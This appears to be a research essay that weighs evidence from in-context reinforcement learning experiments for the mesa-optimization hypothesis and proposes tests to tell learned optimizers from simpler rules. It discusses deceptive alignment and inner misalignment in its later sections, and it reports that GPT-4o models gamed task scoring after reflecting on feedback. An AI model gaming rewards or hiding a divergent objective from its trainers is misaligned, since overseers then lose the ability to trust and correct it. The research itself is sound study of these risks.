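*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor that uses the DPT approach instead of algorithm distillation. The 928-million-parameter model learned to predict the demonstrator's action from a shuffled record of experience. Since the record has no order, the model can't have learned by copying gradual improvement. It trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, and the researchers held back another 46.

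With 2,500 steps of a demonstrator's behaviour in its context, the model scored above 75% on the held-out tasks of four domains:

| Domain | What was new in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts | 102% |
| ControlGym (physical systems) | Other systems, mostly similar to those in training | 100% |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Mixed weather for familiar buildings | 92% |
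| CityLearn (energy use) | Later months of the year | 78% |

These scores are high, but most of the changes to the tasks were modest, and a good policy may carry over to a new road without any learning. Two other results support this explanation. In MetaDrive and ControlGym, the model came close to the demonstrators on its training tasks from the first episode, with nothing in its context. And when the researchers varied the amount of demonstration on held-out tasks from 500 to 4,000 steps, more demonstration helped in only one of these four domains, SinerGym. If extra experience makes no difference, a high score shows that a policy transfers, but not that the model can learn.

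Tasks of a new kind appeared mainly in two other domains, Meta-World, which uses a robot arm, and Bi-DexHands, which uses two robot hands. Given demonstrations, the new model improved on the first Vintix by 63% on the arm tasks and 17% on the hand tasks. When it started with an empty context instead, it did worse than with demonstrations in these two domains and about equally well in the other eight. The model was better at imitating a new task than at learning one by trial and error, as a general reinforcement learning algorithm would need to do.

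On familiar arm tasks with new goal positions, the model reached 85% without any demonstrations. It could evidently work out where to go more easily than what to do. This result fits task inference, and perhaps recall of rewarded positions, better than a general learned update rule.

Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the model explores poorly. They also note that it had less than one training step per parameter, while research on language models suggests about 20 tokens per parameter, so more data might change this result.

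Neither Vintix model can attempt tasks from an entirely new domain. Each needs input and output networks that fit the task's observations and actions, and it has these only for groups of tasks from training. One of the five held-out hand tasks had a combination of observations and actions that no training task shared, so the larger model could not attempt it, and the researchers gave it a score of zero.

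## What do the results imply for the mesa-optimization hypothesis?

The mesa-optimization hypothesis combines four claims that need separate evidence:

- A neural network can represent an optimizer.
- Ordinary training tends to produce one.
- The optimizer searches for options that score well on an explicit objective.
- This objective can differ from the one the designers intended.

A network might be able to represent an optimizer that training would never find, or it might contain an optimizer that searches for exactly what its designers wanted. People who disagreed about the importance of algorithm distillation often had different claims in mind.

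### Can a network represent an optimizer?

The best evidence that sequence models can learn optimizers comes from the simpler networks of Liang and Lai and of von Oswald and colleagues. The trained weights of these networks closely matched known constructions for SARSA updates and gradient steps.

Algorithm distillation mainly removes a practical doubt about memory. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour mesa-optimization, because a network that can save intermediate results can spend longer on a complicated calculation. In 2019 they described networks that store information across episodes as "completely hypothetical", although RL² had already carried its memory from one episode to the next. A distilled transformer gets such a memory simply by having several episodes in its context.

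Commentators disagree about whether a gradient step inside a network makes the network an optimizer. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, called the first results of von Oswald and colleagues strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that these networks compute one fixed function, which happens to be the gradient step for squared error, and contain no general gradient descent procedure that could be redirected to another loss.

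Suppose the network has seen the values 1, 2 and 9, and its current estimate is 3. Raising the estimate toward the mean, 4, reduces the squared error, while lowering it toward the median, 2, reduces the absolute error. A general optimizer could do either, depending on the loss it was given, but the trained layer would always raise the estimate. nostalgebraist argued that without some requirement like this ability to handle different losses, the word "optimizer" would apply to any program, because any program maximizes some function that rewards doing exactly what the program does.

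Another participant agreed that an optimizer should be retargetable but found it hard to say what counts as retargetable. They asked whether it would be enough if a prompt could switch a network between three losses, and how much of a circuit one can change before it becomes a different circuit.

A learned reinforcement learning update seems to meet this standard somewhat better than a regression layer does. Its rewards are part of the input, so the same circuit would steer the agent towards whichever square the environment rewards. But the recall rule, which doesn't optimize anything, is retargetable in the same way, since it also leads the agent to a new goal whenever the goal changes between tasks.

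Dalrymple conceded that the regression networks only improve the fit of an internal model to the data in the context, and do not choose outputs by their consequences in the world. He thought the result still countered one argument against mesa-optimization, that an internal optimization algorithm would be too inefficient or unnatural for training to find. The result did not show whether training favours optimizers that choose outputs by their consequences.

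### How powerful could such an optimizer be?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitation cannot reproduce a long learning process. A program such as DQN updates its weights over millions of steps, with later updates building on earlier ones. A transformer that imitates it has to get the same results from its activations alone. Byrnes accepts that a forward pass can imitate a few weight updates, but he thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of updates produce is to run them. He hesitates to take the algorithm distillation paper at face value.

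One commenter attributed the problem to the architecture rather than imitation. A transformer with D layers can take only about D gradient steps in a row, regardless of context length or training. Standard algorithms repeat the same update, so a network with a suitable recurrent memory might learn the update and keep applying it. Another commenter pointed out that language models can write down conclusions and build on them later. Byrnes replied that the model has to reinterpret those notes within a single forward pass each time it produces a token.

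Byrnes also questioned the evidence from Kirsch and colleagues, who had reported that distilled agents could learn quite different control tasks. In one of their plots, the agent far outperforms its PPO teacher over 31 episodes. Byrnes suspects that the agent had also trained on later episodes, in which the teacher had become much better. He compared this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss and then doing it in two, which shows that you learned how to beat the boss, not how to learn. A commenter who had cited the plot largely accepted this, but still thought that the results on new tasks showed more. The comparison fits Dark Room less well, since each task there puts the goal in a new place and the agent has to find it.

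Still, the agent in Dark Room has little to discover. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, and by that measure identifying one of 81 goals takes log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. Finding both the key and the door in Key-to-Door takes about 12.7. The weights can already encode what each move does and how to reach a known square. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a frozen network could contain an optimizer that discovers much more.

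### Copied or unasked for?

If a distilled transformer did contain a faithful copy of A3C, it would be a trained network with an optimizer inside, but A3C would also have generated its training data. Mesa-optimization in the 2019 sense is optimization that arises because it helps with some other task, whereas algorithm distillation trains the network to reproduce an optimizer's behaviour.

In 2022, one reader called the model a proof of concept for a powerful implicit mesa-optimizer, and evidence that current architectures could easily become misaligned in this way. Another thought it supported the view that generative models can contain agents, but not that models trained as generators or useful tools will suddenly develop one internally. The more cautious reading fits the experiments better, but it still assumes that the network contains a learner rather than a simpler rule that produces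 similar results.

RL² training rewards only the outcome, so the network has no learner to copy. But Duan and colleagues chose tasks that require adaptation and gave the network a memory that lasted across episodes, so they too designed the training to produce a learner. In 2018 Jane Wang, Matt Botvinick and others at DeepMind described recurrent networks that had learned to learn in much the same way, apparently to the surprise of the researchers who first noticed it. The table compares these cases with language models and with noise distillation, where the data came from an oracle with gradually decreasing noise.

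| Training | Learner in the data | Reward in the training criterion | In-context learning was the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noise distillation | No | No | Yes |
| RL² | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind's recurrent networks | No | Yes | Not at first |
| Next-word prediction | Some, in human writing | No | Not necessarily |

Noise distillation shows that in-context learning can arise without a learner to copy, but not that it takes an optimizer.

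A copied optimizer could still matter for safety. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network may need something like human judgment to predict human behaviour, and that a system able to reason about optimization could use the same mechanisms to do its own optimizing. Language models are trained to predict text in which people learn, plan and pursue goals. Algorithm distillation resembles this on a small scale, since training a network to predict a learner produced one that improves at tasks itself, but it doesn't show a network using what it copied for a purpose of its own.

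Writers on alignment often overstate the evidence that training on diverse tasks leads models to search. *Institutional AI* (2026) asserts that such training favours compact algorithms with their own internal search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the weaker claim that search can help when a model has to handle many different inputs, including in next-word prediction. The experiments with varied tasks support part of this. With enough tasks, networks did replace memorized answers with more general methods, but general methods include ridge regression and induction heads, which don't need to compare plans.

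Some pressures also work against mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues expected a preference for short descriptions to favour mesa-optimizers, but a limit on computing time to favour heuristics worked out in advance. A distilled transformer with four layers has very little time to search before each action. Training also has to reach the optimizer through small improvements, which is difficult if the algorithm doesn't help until most of it is in place.

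### The 2020 debate over learning that nobody programmed

The DeepMind paper had already started a debate on many of these questions. Adam Scholl summarized the paper and an interview with Botvinick in the 2020 essay *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning on series of related tasks, and they kept improving at a task after their weights had stopped changing. When the payout odds alternated between stable and volatile periods, the networks adjusted faster in the volatile ones, as people do. Their learning rate also came to differ greatly from that of the algorithm that trained them. Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence of a strong tendency towards it.

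Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic reinforcement learning theory predicts the result. If an agent doesn't know which bandit arm gives the most reward, the optimal policy has to depend on past rewards, and he thought nobody should be surprised when training finds a nearly optimal policy. Because a network could behave this way with or without searching, Shah considered the paper "~zero evidence" that the weights encode a search algorithm. If "mesa-optimization" only means learning without gradient descent, he could not imagine an intelligent system that lacked it, so he thought the paper should not change anyone's mind about mesa-optimization in that sense either.

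Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, offered a rule that could solve one of the tasks. With 90% probability, the agent picks the image that brought the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise picks at random. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI research closely, replied that this rule is suboptimal and that the activity of the networks' units pointed to something closer to Bayesian inference. But this gives little support to the claim that the networks search, because in Gwern's account, training works out a good learning strategy in advance, and the finished network can apply a fairly simple decision rule to a few running statistics.

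Scholl found it hard to see how a network could reliably find its way out of a maze without doing something that could be called search, and joked about being a "search panpsychist". Shah replied that on such a broad view, any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could make the hypothesis more likely.

Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, agreed that the result didn't reveal anything about the networks' internal structure, but he argued that some tasks require a model to learn. Suppose that every efficient way of acting nearly optimally involves some operation X. Either the model performs X or the training algorithm performs it for the model. But the training algorithm can only respond after the model has acted, so if choosing the action requires X, the model has to perform X itself.

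Vladimir Mikulik, another of the 2019 authors, doubted that "learning" was the right word for X. He associated learning with a lasting change, which affects the agent's next step, and by then an outer algorithm could have updated the weights to the same effect. He suggested that networks track rewards in their activations for a different reason, which is that the small steps of gradient descent record recent events poorly. Hubinger then gave the example of a language model, which has to learn from a prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik accepted the example but noted that a task can require learning in this sense without requiring an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

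In algorithm distillation, a network that predicts a learner's actions has to respond to earlier rewards. Hubinger's argument explains why this must happen in the forward pass, but not what computation the forward pass performs. The distilled transformer fits Mikulik's description of learning only if the context counts as part of the learner, because only the context changes from one step to the next.

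Demski first called the DeepMind result significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common. After Shah's criticism, he called it only a small amount of evidence, but he was still more worried about inner alignment than before. He saw a continuous range between locating a task already learned in training and learning a new one on the fly. Training data tightly constrain a system that only locates tasks, while one that learns on the fly has more opportunity to pursue the wrong goal competently. Demski saw no reason why larger models would stop moving toward learning on the fly. He found it somewhat encouraging that the problem would probably appear while systems were still only moderately capable.

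His concern applies whether or not the network searches, which is its main advantage over arguments from the 2019 definition. But it depends on how far a system has moved along that range, and a transformer that handles new goals in a familiar room hasn't moved very far.

### Is there a search for an explicit objective?

A network could predict the source algorithm's actions well by reproducing the updates of A3C, or by reproducing only the effects of those updates, such as a growing tendency to walk towards rewarded squares. Only a network that reproduced the updates themselves would qualify as an optimizer under the 2019 definition, with expected return as its objective.

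Participants in the 2020 discussion considered whether a network that simulates a searching agent would itself be searching. Demski had supposed that the smallest circuit that could simulate such an agent would store the results of the search in compressed form. Others objected that running the search can take far less space than storing its results. They seemed to agree, roughly, that the smallest circuit would run the search unless the search took exponentially long, in which case storing the answers would take no more space.

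In Dark Room, the transformer doesn't need to learn a planner, because it has enough capacity to store the best moves. There are 81 possible goals and 81 possible positions, so a complete table of best moves has 6,561 entries, while the transformer has more than a million weights. Many of these moves also follow one simple rule, which is to reduce the distance to the goal.

Sam Marks would have been more impressed by an agent that was trained on Dark Room and could learn a quite different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. He wrote in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* that this would be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer. It would certainly be strong evidence of a fairly general learning algorithm. Shah's objection would still apply to inferring internal search from such an algorithm, although it would be harder to think of a simple rule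 that explained the behaviour.

The networks in *From Memories to Maps* seemed to look up stored results instead of planning when they chose an action. This is evidence against one kind of search, but not against others. How much it matters depends on why one cares about search. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they ultimately worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search would give a system coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

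### What would the network's objective be?

Algorithm distillation involves at least three objectives that are easy to confuse. The network is trained to predict the source algorithm's actions accurately. The source algorithm learns to maximize reward. Laskin and colleagues wanted a network that earns high rewards on new tasks.

Inner misalignment isn't necessarily bad for the people using a system. A network that pursued reward would be misaligned in the strict sense of the 2019 paper, because its training criterion was to predict the learner, but it would do what its designers wanted. If it aimed only to predict the learner, it would be aligned with that criterion and would repeat the learner's mistakes.

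In an ordinary Dark Room test, an agent that maximized reward, one that copied a successful learner and one that followed the recall rule would all return to a known goal, so their behavior would look alike. The last would have no internal objective.

Some results slightly favor copying as the explanation. Son and colleagues report that distilled models inherit the slowness of their source algorithms, which would not help a network that simply chose the actions with the highest expected reward. The noise-distilled networks that learned only to collect the key also suggest a copied routine.

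Training also discourages pure reward-seeking while the source algorithm still performs poorly, but this correction stops when training ends. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model's outputs then depend only on its internal workings, regardless of the criterion that selected them.

RL² differs because it is trained to maximize reward. A commenter on Scholl's essay doubted that the learner inside such a network could acquire an unrecognizable goal, since training had selected it for doing well at the same tasks. The commenter thought it would at worst be too specialized. RL²'s apparent habit of choosing odd-numbered arms in the bandit experiment is an example of such overspecialization. It resembles the maze agent's preference for red objects, but it is weaker evidence of a wrong objective because the network may have explored badly without ranking arms by whether they were odd-numbered.

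Wrong goals do not require search. Critics of the 2019 definition cite a game with chests and keys, in which a small network can learn to head for the nearest key without any explicit search. A distilled transformer with a recall rule could fail in a similar way if the goal moved during a run, by returning to a square that no longer gave a reward. A fixed rule would explain this behaviour just as well as the claim that the transformer "wanted" the square and not the reward.

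A more worrying possibility in the 2019 paper is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue another objective later. This requires the model to have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, to know something about the selection process, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Nothing in the algorithm distillation experiments suggests any of these. The distilled agent does give up immediate reward to explore, which can pay off in later episodes, but so did the agents it learned to imitate. The reader who had called the model a proof of concept also cautioned that the results were not evidence of a model sacrificing reward in early episodes to gain more later.

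In algorithm distillation, the network also receives the rewards for a new task only through its input. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish information about an objective that arrives this way from information that training builds into the model. If the network had learned a general update, its objective might be best described as increasing whatever reward appears in its input. Anyone who controlled those rewards could then redirect the agent without changing its weights. This would also be possible if the network had learned the recall rule, but only for the kinds of task that rule can handle.

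### Language models that learn from feedback

Language models make this less hypothetical because their users can supply both the task and the feedback in ordinary text. The essay *What is inner alignment?* treats a model that reasons step by step about an optimization problem as using a learned optimizer, and defines inner alignment as the alignment of such optimizers. This definition is much easier to apply than the 2019 one, but an optimizer that works on a problem stated in the prompt need not have an objective of its own.

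*Reward Is Enough* draws the boldest conclusion from algorithm distillation. It argues that the distilled network cannot have memorized its training tasks, because it still learned when the good arms changed places, so the only plausible hypothesis seems to be that the forward pass implements a reinforcement learning algorithm. This leaves out possibilities between these two, such as a simple rule for when to switch arms.

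In the paper's own experiments, a language model retries a task with its earlier answers and their scores in its prompt. On tasks from arithmetic puzzles to creative writing, answers improved as this record grew and got worse when the researchers shortened it or removed the scores. The paper calls this a "duck test", meaning that if the process looks and behaves like reinforcement learning, it probably is. Because the test examines only behaviour, it can justify the name "in-context reinforcement learning" but cannot establish mesa-optimization, which concerns internal structure.

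Part of the optimization also came from the prompts. In one version, they alternated between instructions to give an answer unlike any before and instructions to build on the highest-scoring answers, so an ordinary program controlled when the model explored and when it exploited. In another version, the model chose between the two itself, though the prompt still listed them as the options. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*, which gave models only raw attempts and rewards, found that the rewards had a much weaker effect.

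*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports a more direct safety problem: specification gaming, in which a model earns a high reward without completing the intended task. In one well-known case, a boat-racing agent kept collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. Earlier researchers had produced such behaviour in language models by training them on a series of tasks that invited it. In the new experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, gamed tasks without this training, after repeatedly reflecting on feedback in their context.

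The gap between reward and intention in these experiments came from exploitable scoring in the tasks. The models did not need a hidden mesa-objective to exploit that scoring, so the result is poor evidence for the 2019 hypothesis. It is better evidence for Demski's concern, because feedback led the models to strategies they had not been specially trained to use, even though their weights stayed the same. A test of their first attempts could therefore have missed the problem.

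## Which experiments would make the evidence stronger?

The same learning curves have led people to opposite conclusions partly because several explanations predict those curves about equally well. A result favours one explanation over another only if the two give it different probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(result | explanation 1) / P(result | explanation 2)

The last factor is called the likelihood ratio. The following table compares a general learner with a network that only infers which task from a familiar family it faces. The two start at even odds, and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

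| Test | General learner succeeds | Family-specific inference succeeds | Odds after success | Odds after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| New rules | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1.9 |

Success under new rules would be strong evidence that the network is a general learner, while success on a new goal would add very little evidence because a narrower learner would probably manage it too.

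Repeating the easy test doesn't strengthen the evidence much. Twenty independent successes on new goals would raise the odds to about three to one, but a network that can reach one new goal can probably reach the others for the same reason.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of the plainest version of each explanation. A real network could combine several of them.

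| Test | Recall rule | Task inference | Learned update | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal moves | Returns to the old square while its reward is in the context | Unclear, unless goals moved in training | Gives up after some unrewarded visits | Changes route once its estimate of the goal changes |
| The controls swap | Walks the wrong way | Fails, unless training had similar swaps | Recovers gradually | Fails if its model of the controls is fixed |
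| A penalty blocks the direct route | Walks through it | Unclear, unless training had penalties | Learns over several episodes whether to avoid it | Weighs it against the detour at once |
| A poor reward competes with a better one | May return to the poor one | Unclear, unless training had both kinds | Comes to prefer the better one | Prefers the better one |
| Earlier episodes change order | No effect | No effect | Possibly some effect | No effect |
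| The network has more layers | Little benefit | No special benefit for distant goals | Most benefit for distant goals | Most benefit for long routes |
| Researchers reverse an internal score | No score to reverse | Depends on how it stores beliefs | Prefers what it used to avoid | Competently pursues the worst option |

### Moving the goal and swapping the controls

Researchers could let a distilled transformer find the goal in Dark Room and return to it for ten episodes, then move the goal to the opposite side of the room and count how often the agent goes back to the old square. With a four-episode context, any agent loses the old reward from its input four episodes after the move, so only its behaviour before then is informative. A 20-episode context would make it easier to tell whether the agent had unlearned the old goal or the old reward had dropped out of its context.

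*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* warns that a network may fail such a test because its training never included a change, or pass it by simply relying on recent experience. The survey recommends removing the reward evidence that follows the change. If the agent still abandons the old square, the lack of reward there did not cause it to leave.

The survey also proposes a measure of how much outdated experience lowers an agent's reward. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 16 per episode when its context holds two episodes with the new goal, but only 10 when two episodes with the old goal come before them. The outdated episodes have then lowered its reward by 6 per episode.

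Demircan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama. In some versions of their two-step task, the rewards or the effects of the moves changed midway. In the runs they show, the feature resembling a TD error jumped at surprising events, much as a Q-learning program's error did. This is encouraging evidence that Llama learned an update rule, but they show only a few runs.

A harder test is to change what each action does. Lee and colleagues tested their decision-pretrained transformer in a Dark Room with the goal fixed in a corner and the effects of the actions shuffled. For each of 20 shuffles held out from training, 100 recorded steps were enough for it to reach the optimal return of 83. But it had trained on other shuffles, so its training already included varied controls. Running the same test on a network trained only with normal controls would show whether it can adapt to a kind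 of change that was absent from its training.

Failure there would be hard to interpret, because the whole record would be unlike the training data. An intermediate version could help, in which the network has trained on some changed controls but not on the change used in the test. For example, training could include rooms that swap left with right or up with down, while the test swaps left with up.

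### Penalties and decoys

Put the goal four squares to the right of the starting square, and a penalty halfway along the direct path. The agent can walk through the penalty or take a detour that is two steps longer. In a 20-step episode, it would earn:

| Penalty | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| −1 | 16 | 15 |
| −5 | 12 | 15 |

An agent that weighs the total reward should accept the small penalty and avoid the large one. An agent following a recall rule would walk through both, and one following a rule against ever repeating a penalty would avoid both. If the context already shows the goal and the penalty, a planner could make the right choice immediately, whereas a learned update might need several more episodes.

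A network trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 has never received a negative reward, so it might respond erratically to a penalty for that reason alone. To rule this out, training could include penalties in other places, but never between the start and the goal.

A decoy can avoid the problem by using only familiar rewards. Suppose a square two steps from the start gives a reward of 1 on about a third of the steps spent there, and a square four steps away gives 1 on every step. The context shows 19 steps on the near square with six rewards, and three steps on the far square with three rewards. Researchers would test the model with the far visit both before and after the near one. A model that counts rewards would go to the near square in both cases, and one that tracks average reward would go to the far square. A model that returns to the latest reward would go to whichever square was visited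 last.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) reports the closest existing experiments. In one of its bandit tasks, a safe arm always gave a reward of 0.5, while the other arms averaged 0, though some were better than the safe arm. Four of five RL² networks learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of exactly 50 over 100 pulls. UCB averaged 116.8 and Thompson sampling 123.3. RL² did well when the safe arm gave no reward.

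Norman and Clune trace the failure to training. Early on, a network can't yet use a good arm when it finds one, so exploring lowers its reward and it learns not to explore. Their method avoids this by training separate policies for exploring and exploiting, and it averaged 127.7.

They found the same problem in Dark Treasure Rooms, where hidden squares give rewards from −4 to 2, with a negative average. RL² hardly moved and earned 0.2 over ten episodes, compared with 2.0 for their method. A network can therefore fail a decoy test because it never learned to explore, even if it can compare rewards well. Filling the context with visits to both squares removes this confound. The experiments also used reinforcement learning to train networks on the decoys themselves, so they don't show how a distilled transformer would react to its first decoy.

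Researchers can also change the rewards that an agent sees while keeping the true rewards the same. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) did this to decision-pretrained transformers in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. In their bandit experiments, an attacker added a learned amount to each arm's reward on a fraction of the pulls, with a penalty for large changes. Transformers trained against such attackers performed better under attack than standard bandit algorithms, including ones designed for corrupted rewards.

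That work was about defence, so its attackers looked for the changes that did the most damage. A test of mechanism would instead fix the change in advance, for example by adding 0.2 to one arm's rewards after 50 pulls, and compare the network's response with what each explanation predicts. It should use an ordinary network, because one trained against attackers may have learned to give less weight to unusual rewards.

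### Rearranging the context

If a distilled transformer extrapolates from improvement across earlier episodes, the order of those episodes should affect how well it plays next. An experiment could show it four episodes from a half-trained agent, all with the same goal, once with returns in the order 2, 5, 8, 11 and once in the order 8, 5, 2, 11. Both versions contain the same rewards and end with the same episode, so neither the amount of evidence nor the latest success could explain a difference in play. Better play after the rising returns would suggest that the transformer had learned something about how agents improve.

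A difference would not show that the network performs updates, since it might only recognize what an improving agent looks like. Finding no difference would also be ambiguous if the source algorithm improved too slowly for the trend to be visible in four episodes. Chen and colleagues found that bandit networks are sensitive to order, but a network may react to order without using it for anything sensible. The prediction made before the test therefore has to specify the direction of the change.

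Splicing together episodes from different runs could separate imitation from learning by reward. In one episode, an agent walks straight to a square in the upper left and stays there without reward. In the other, an agent wanders across a square in the lower right and receives a single reward. A network that continues skilled behaviour would go to the upper left. The recall rule and a learned update would both favour the lower right, so this splice cannot distinguish between them. Training histories rarely contain such a combination, so researchers should first check that the network behaves normally after other splices, such as two successful episodes from different runs with the same goal.

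### Comparing each action with explicit programs

Average return discards most of the information in a run. It would be better to write each candidate algorithm as a program, calculate the probability it gives to every action the network takes, and multiply these probabilities. Suppose the geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.30 for one program and 0.25 for another. After 200 actions, the likelihood ratio is (0.30/0.25)²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁵, in favor of the first program, though both could still describe the network poorly.

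In Dark Room, the candidates should include several recall rules and a Bayesian agent that starts with equal probability on each of the 81 possible goal squares. The agent's exact probabilities are easy to compute. If it has visited 30 squares without reward, each of the other 51 has probability 1/51. One version of the agent would pick one of these squares at random and walk there. The steps before the first reward are the most useful for comparing the candidates, because all good agents behave alike once they have found the goal.

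In a bandit, researchers can choose records on which the candidates disagree. After the six pulls in the earlier two-armed example, UCB picks B while posterior sampling usually picks A. Chen and colleagues compared whole action distributions in this way, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities). Their networks could match Thompson sampling's regret while this distance stayed above zero.

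When Demircan and colleagues compared models of Llama's choices, the model that repeated frequent actions did worse than chance. This excludes that rule, but not a rule that repeats only rewarded actions, which would be the most relevant alternative explanation for a distilled transformer's behavior.

Hand-written rules used for comparison should also have as much freedom as the network. Norman and Clune's agent beat a hand-coded policy in Dark Treasure Rooms by 2.0 to 1.78, but the policy explored optimally for only one episode, while the agent explored for two. Beating a restricted rule is therefore weak evidence of a more sophisticated mechanism.

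### Changing an estimate or a plan inside the network

Researchers can use the same six pulls to precisely test a network distilled from UCB. UCB gives A a score of 1.70 and B a score of 1.84. If researchers find the network's estimate of A's payout, they can raise it and predict the next choice. Raising it by 0.1 brings A's score to 1.80, so the network should still pick B, but raising it by 0.2 brings the score to 1.90, so the network should switch to A.

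Researchers should repeat the edit on many records, compare it with random changes of the same size, and check that it does not also alter the network's count of pulls.

A failed edit would not rule out a learned update. The probe may have found a copy of the estimate that the network doesn't use, or only one of several copies. The probe may also have found a related quantity instead of the estimate, such as the straight-line distance in *From Memories to Maps*.

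Testing for plans requires a different experiment, which checks whether the network represents its route before its first move. There are 35 shortest routes to a goal four squares to the right and three squares up from the start. An agent with a plan might represent the one it will take in advance, while an agent that only reduces its distance to the goal at each step doesn't need to. The network should always take its most likely action in this test, because random choices would make even a planner's route unpredictable.

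But a fixed step-by-step rule also produces a predictable route. A probe of the network's activations would therefore have to predict the route better than a probe given only the positions of the agent and the goal. If it did, researchers could replace the represented route with another of the 35 routes and see whether the agent follows it. Bush and colleagues redirected their Sokoban agent in much the same way, though an agent has far more reason to plan in Sokoban than in an empty room.

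### More layers and more time

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the construction in which each layer performs one TD update. If each square has its own features, a two-layer network that learned this method should handle goals about two moves away, and an eight-layer network should handle goals about eight moves away.

Researchers would have to modify Dark Room for this test, because its coordinates reveal the direction of a known goal at any distance. They could replace the coordinates with arbitrary labels that change from task to task, and add walls. They would then train networks of different depths on the same data. If doubling the layers raised success from 95% to 97% for nearby goals, but from 40% to 80% for distant ones, the extra layers would probably be performing computation that depends on the distance to the goal.

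That pattern would fit either internal search or a learned update. It might also appear because deeper networks are better at difficult tasks in general, so the comparison should include tasks that are equally difficult for another reason, such as noisy observations. Making the deeper networks narrower would keep the number of weights similar.

Another version of the test gives the agent extra time. When Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for 15 more rounds of computation, it solved additional levels. They repeated this with copies saved throughout the first 50 million steps of training, and the copies whose plans were easier to decode tended to gain more from waiting.

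A distilled transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it could store intermediate results at the positions added while it waits. Researchers could test this by making it stand still for five steps and then counting its moves to the goal. But the pause also pushes five older steps out of a full context, and a long pause may look like a beginner's behaviour, which the network would then imitate. Comparing short and long routes after the same pause would control for both effects.

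### Replacing the objective

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) comes close to replacing an objective. The network moved an agent through a maze to find cheese, and 11 of its internal channels appeared to track the cheese's location. Researchers edited these channels to direct the agent to other squares. In 13×13 mazes, the normalized probability of the path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 after they edited one channel and 0.695 after all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

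The same edit in Dark Room would show whether the agent stores a goal location and uses it, but not that the agent searches, because an agent that only recalls a stored location would also walk to it. An edit to how the network evaluates its options would reveal more.

A ten-armed bandit makes this easy to measure. Researchers could fill the context with ten pulls of each arm, so that the network has equal data on all of them, and then reverse the sign of the internal quantity that seems to represent payout. If the reversal only damages the network, it might choose at random and pick the worst arm about 10% of the time. If the network compares arms by this quantity, it should pick the worst arm nearly every time. Consistently picking the worst arm would be good evidence that the network had represented an objective and used it to choose.

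### Changing the training histories

One control is to shuffle the episodes within each learning history, which removes the gradual improvement but keeps the failed episodes. If the distilled transformer still learned to find new goals, that would suggest it doesn't need examples of gradual improvement.

The usual learning curve could be misleading here. Suppose the source agent earned nothing in half of its episodes and 16.5 in each of the others. After scrambling, a perfect imitator would play well only about half the time, even with the goal in its context, and would average about 8. To test whether the model can use that information, researchers could give it a context that contains the goal and have it take its most likely action at each step.

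Another control would train the transformer on histories that show no improvement. Each history would come from an agent frozen at one stage of training, and the stage would vary from history to history. A transformer that imitates these histories should stay at the skill level shown in its context. Any improvement at test time would have to come from something other than imitating improvement, such as a preference for rewarded squares or the way the network samples its actions.

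*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses a related setup in a 10×10 Dark Room. It trains models on purely random or purely expert behaviour for 80 goals, with 1,000 recordings of each kind per goal, and tests them on the other 20 goals. Neither kind of data shows an agent improving. But the paper compares training on Q-targets, which are based on action values, with supervised pretraining, so the training target matters as well as the data. Under ordinary algorithm distillation, purely random histories would only teach a network to move at random. Noise distillation is the opposite control, because its data show improvement that no learner produced.

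Researchers could also change the source algorithm, training one transformer on UCB and another on Thompson sampling with identical bandits. Given the six-pull record, good copies of the two algorithms should usually pick different arms. If the two networks responded alike, at least one would not have learned its source's rule. This comparison needs several networks of each kind because Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can develop different circuits.
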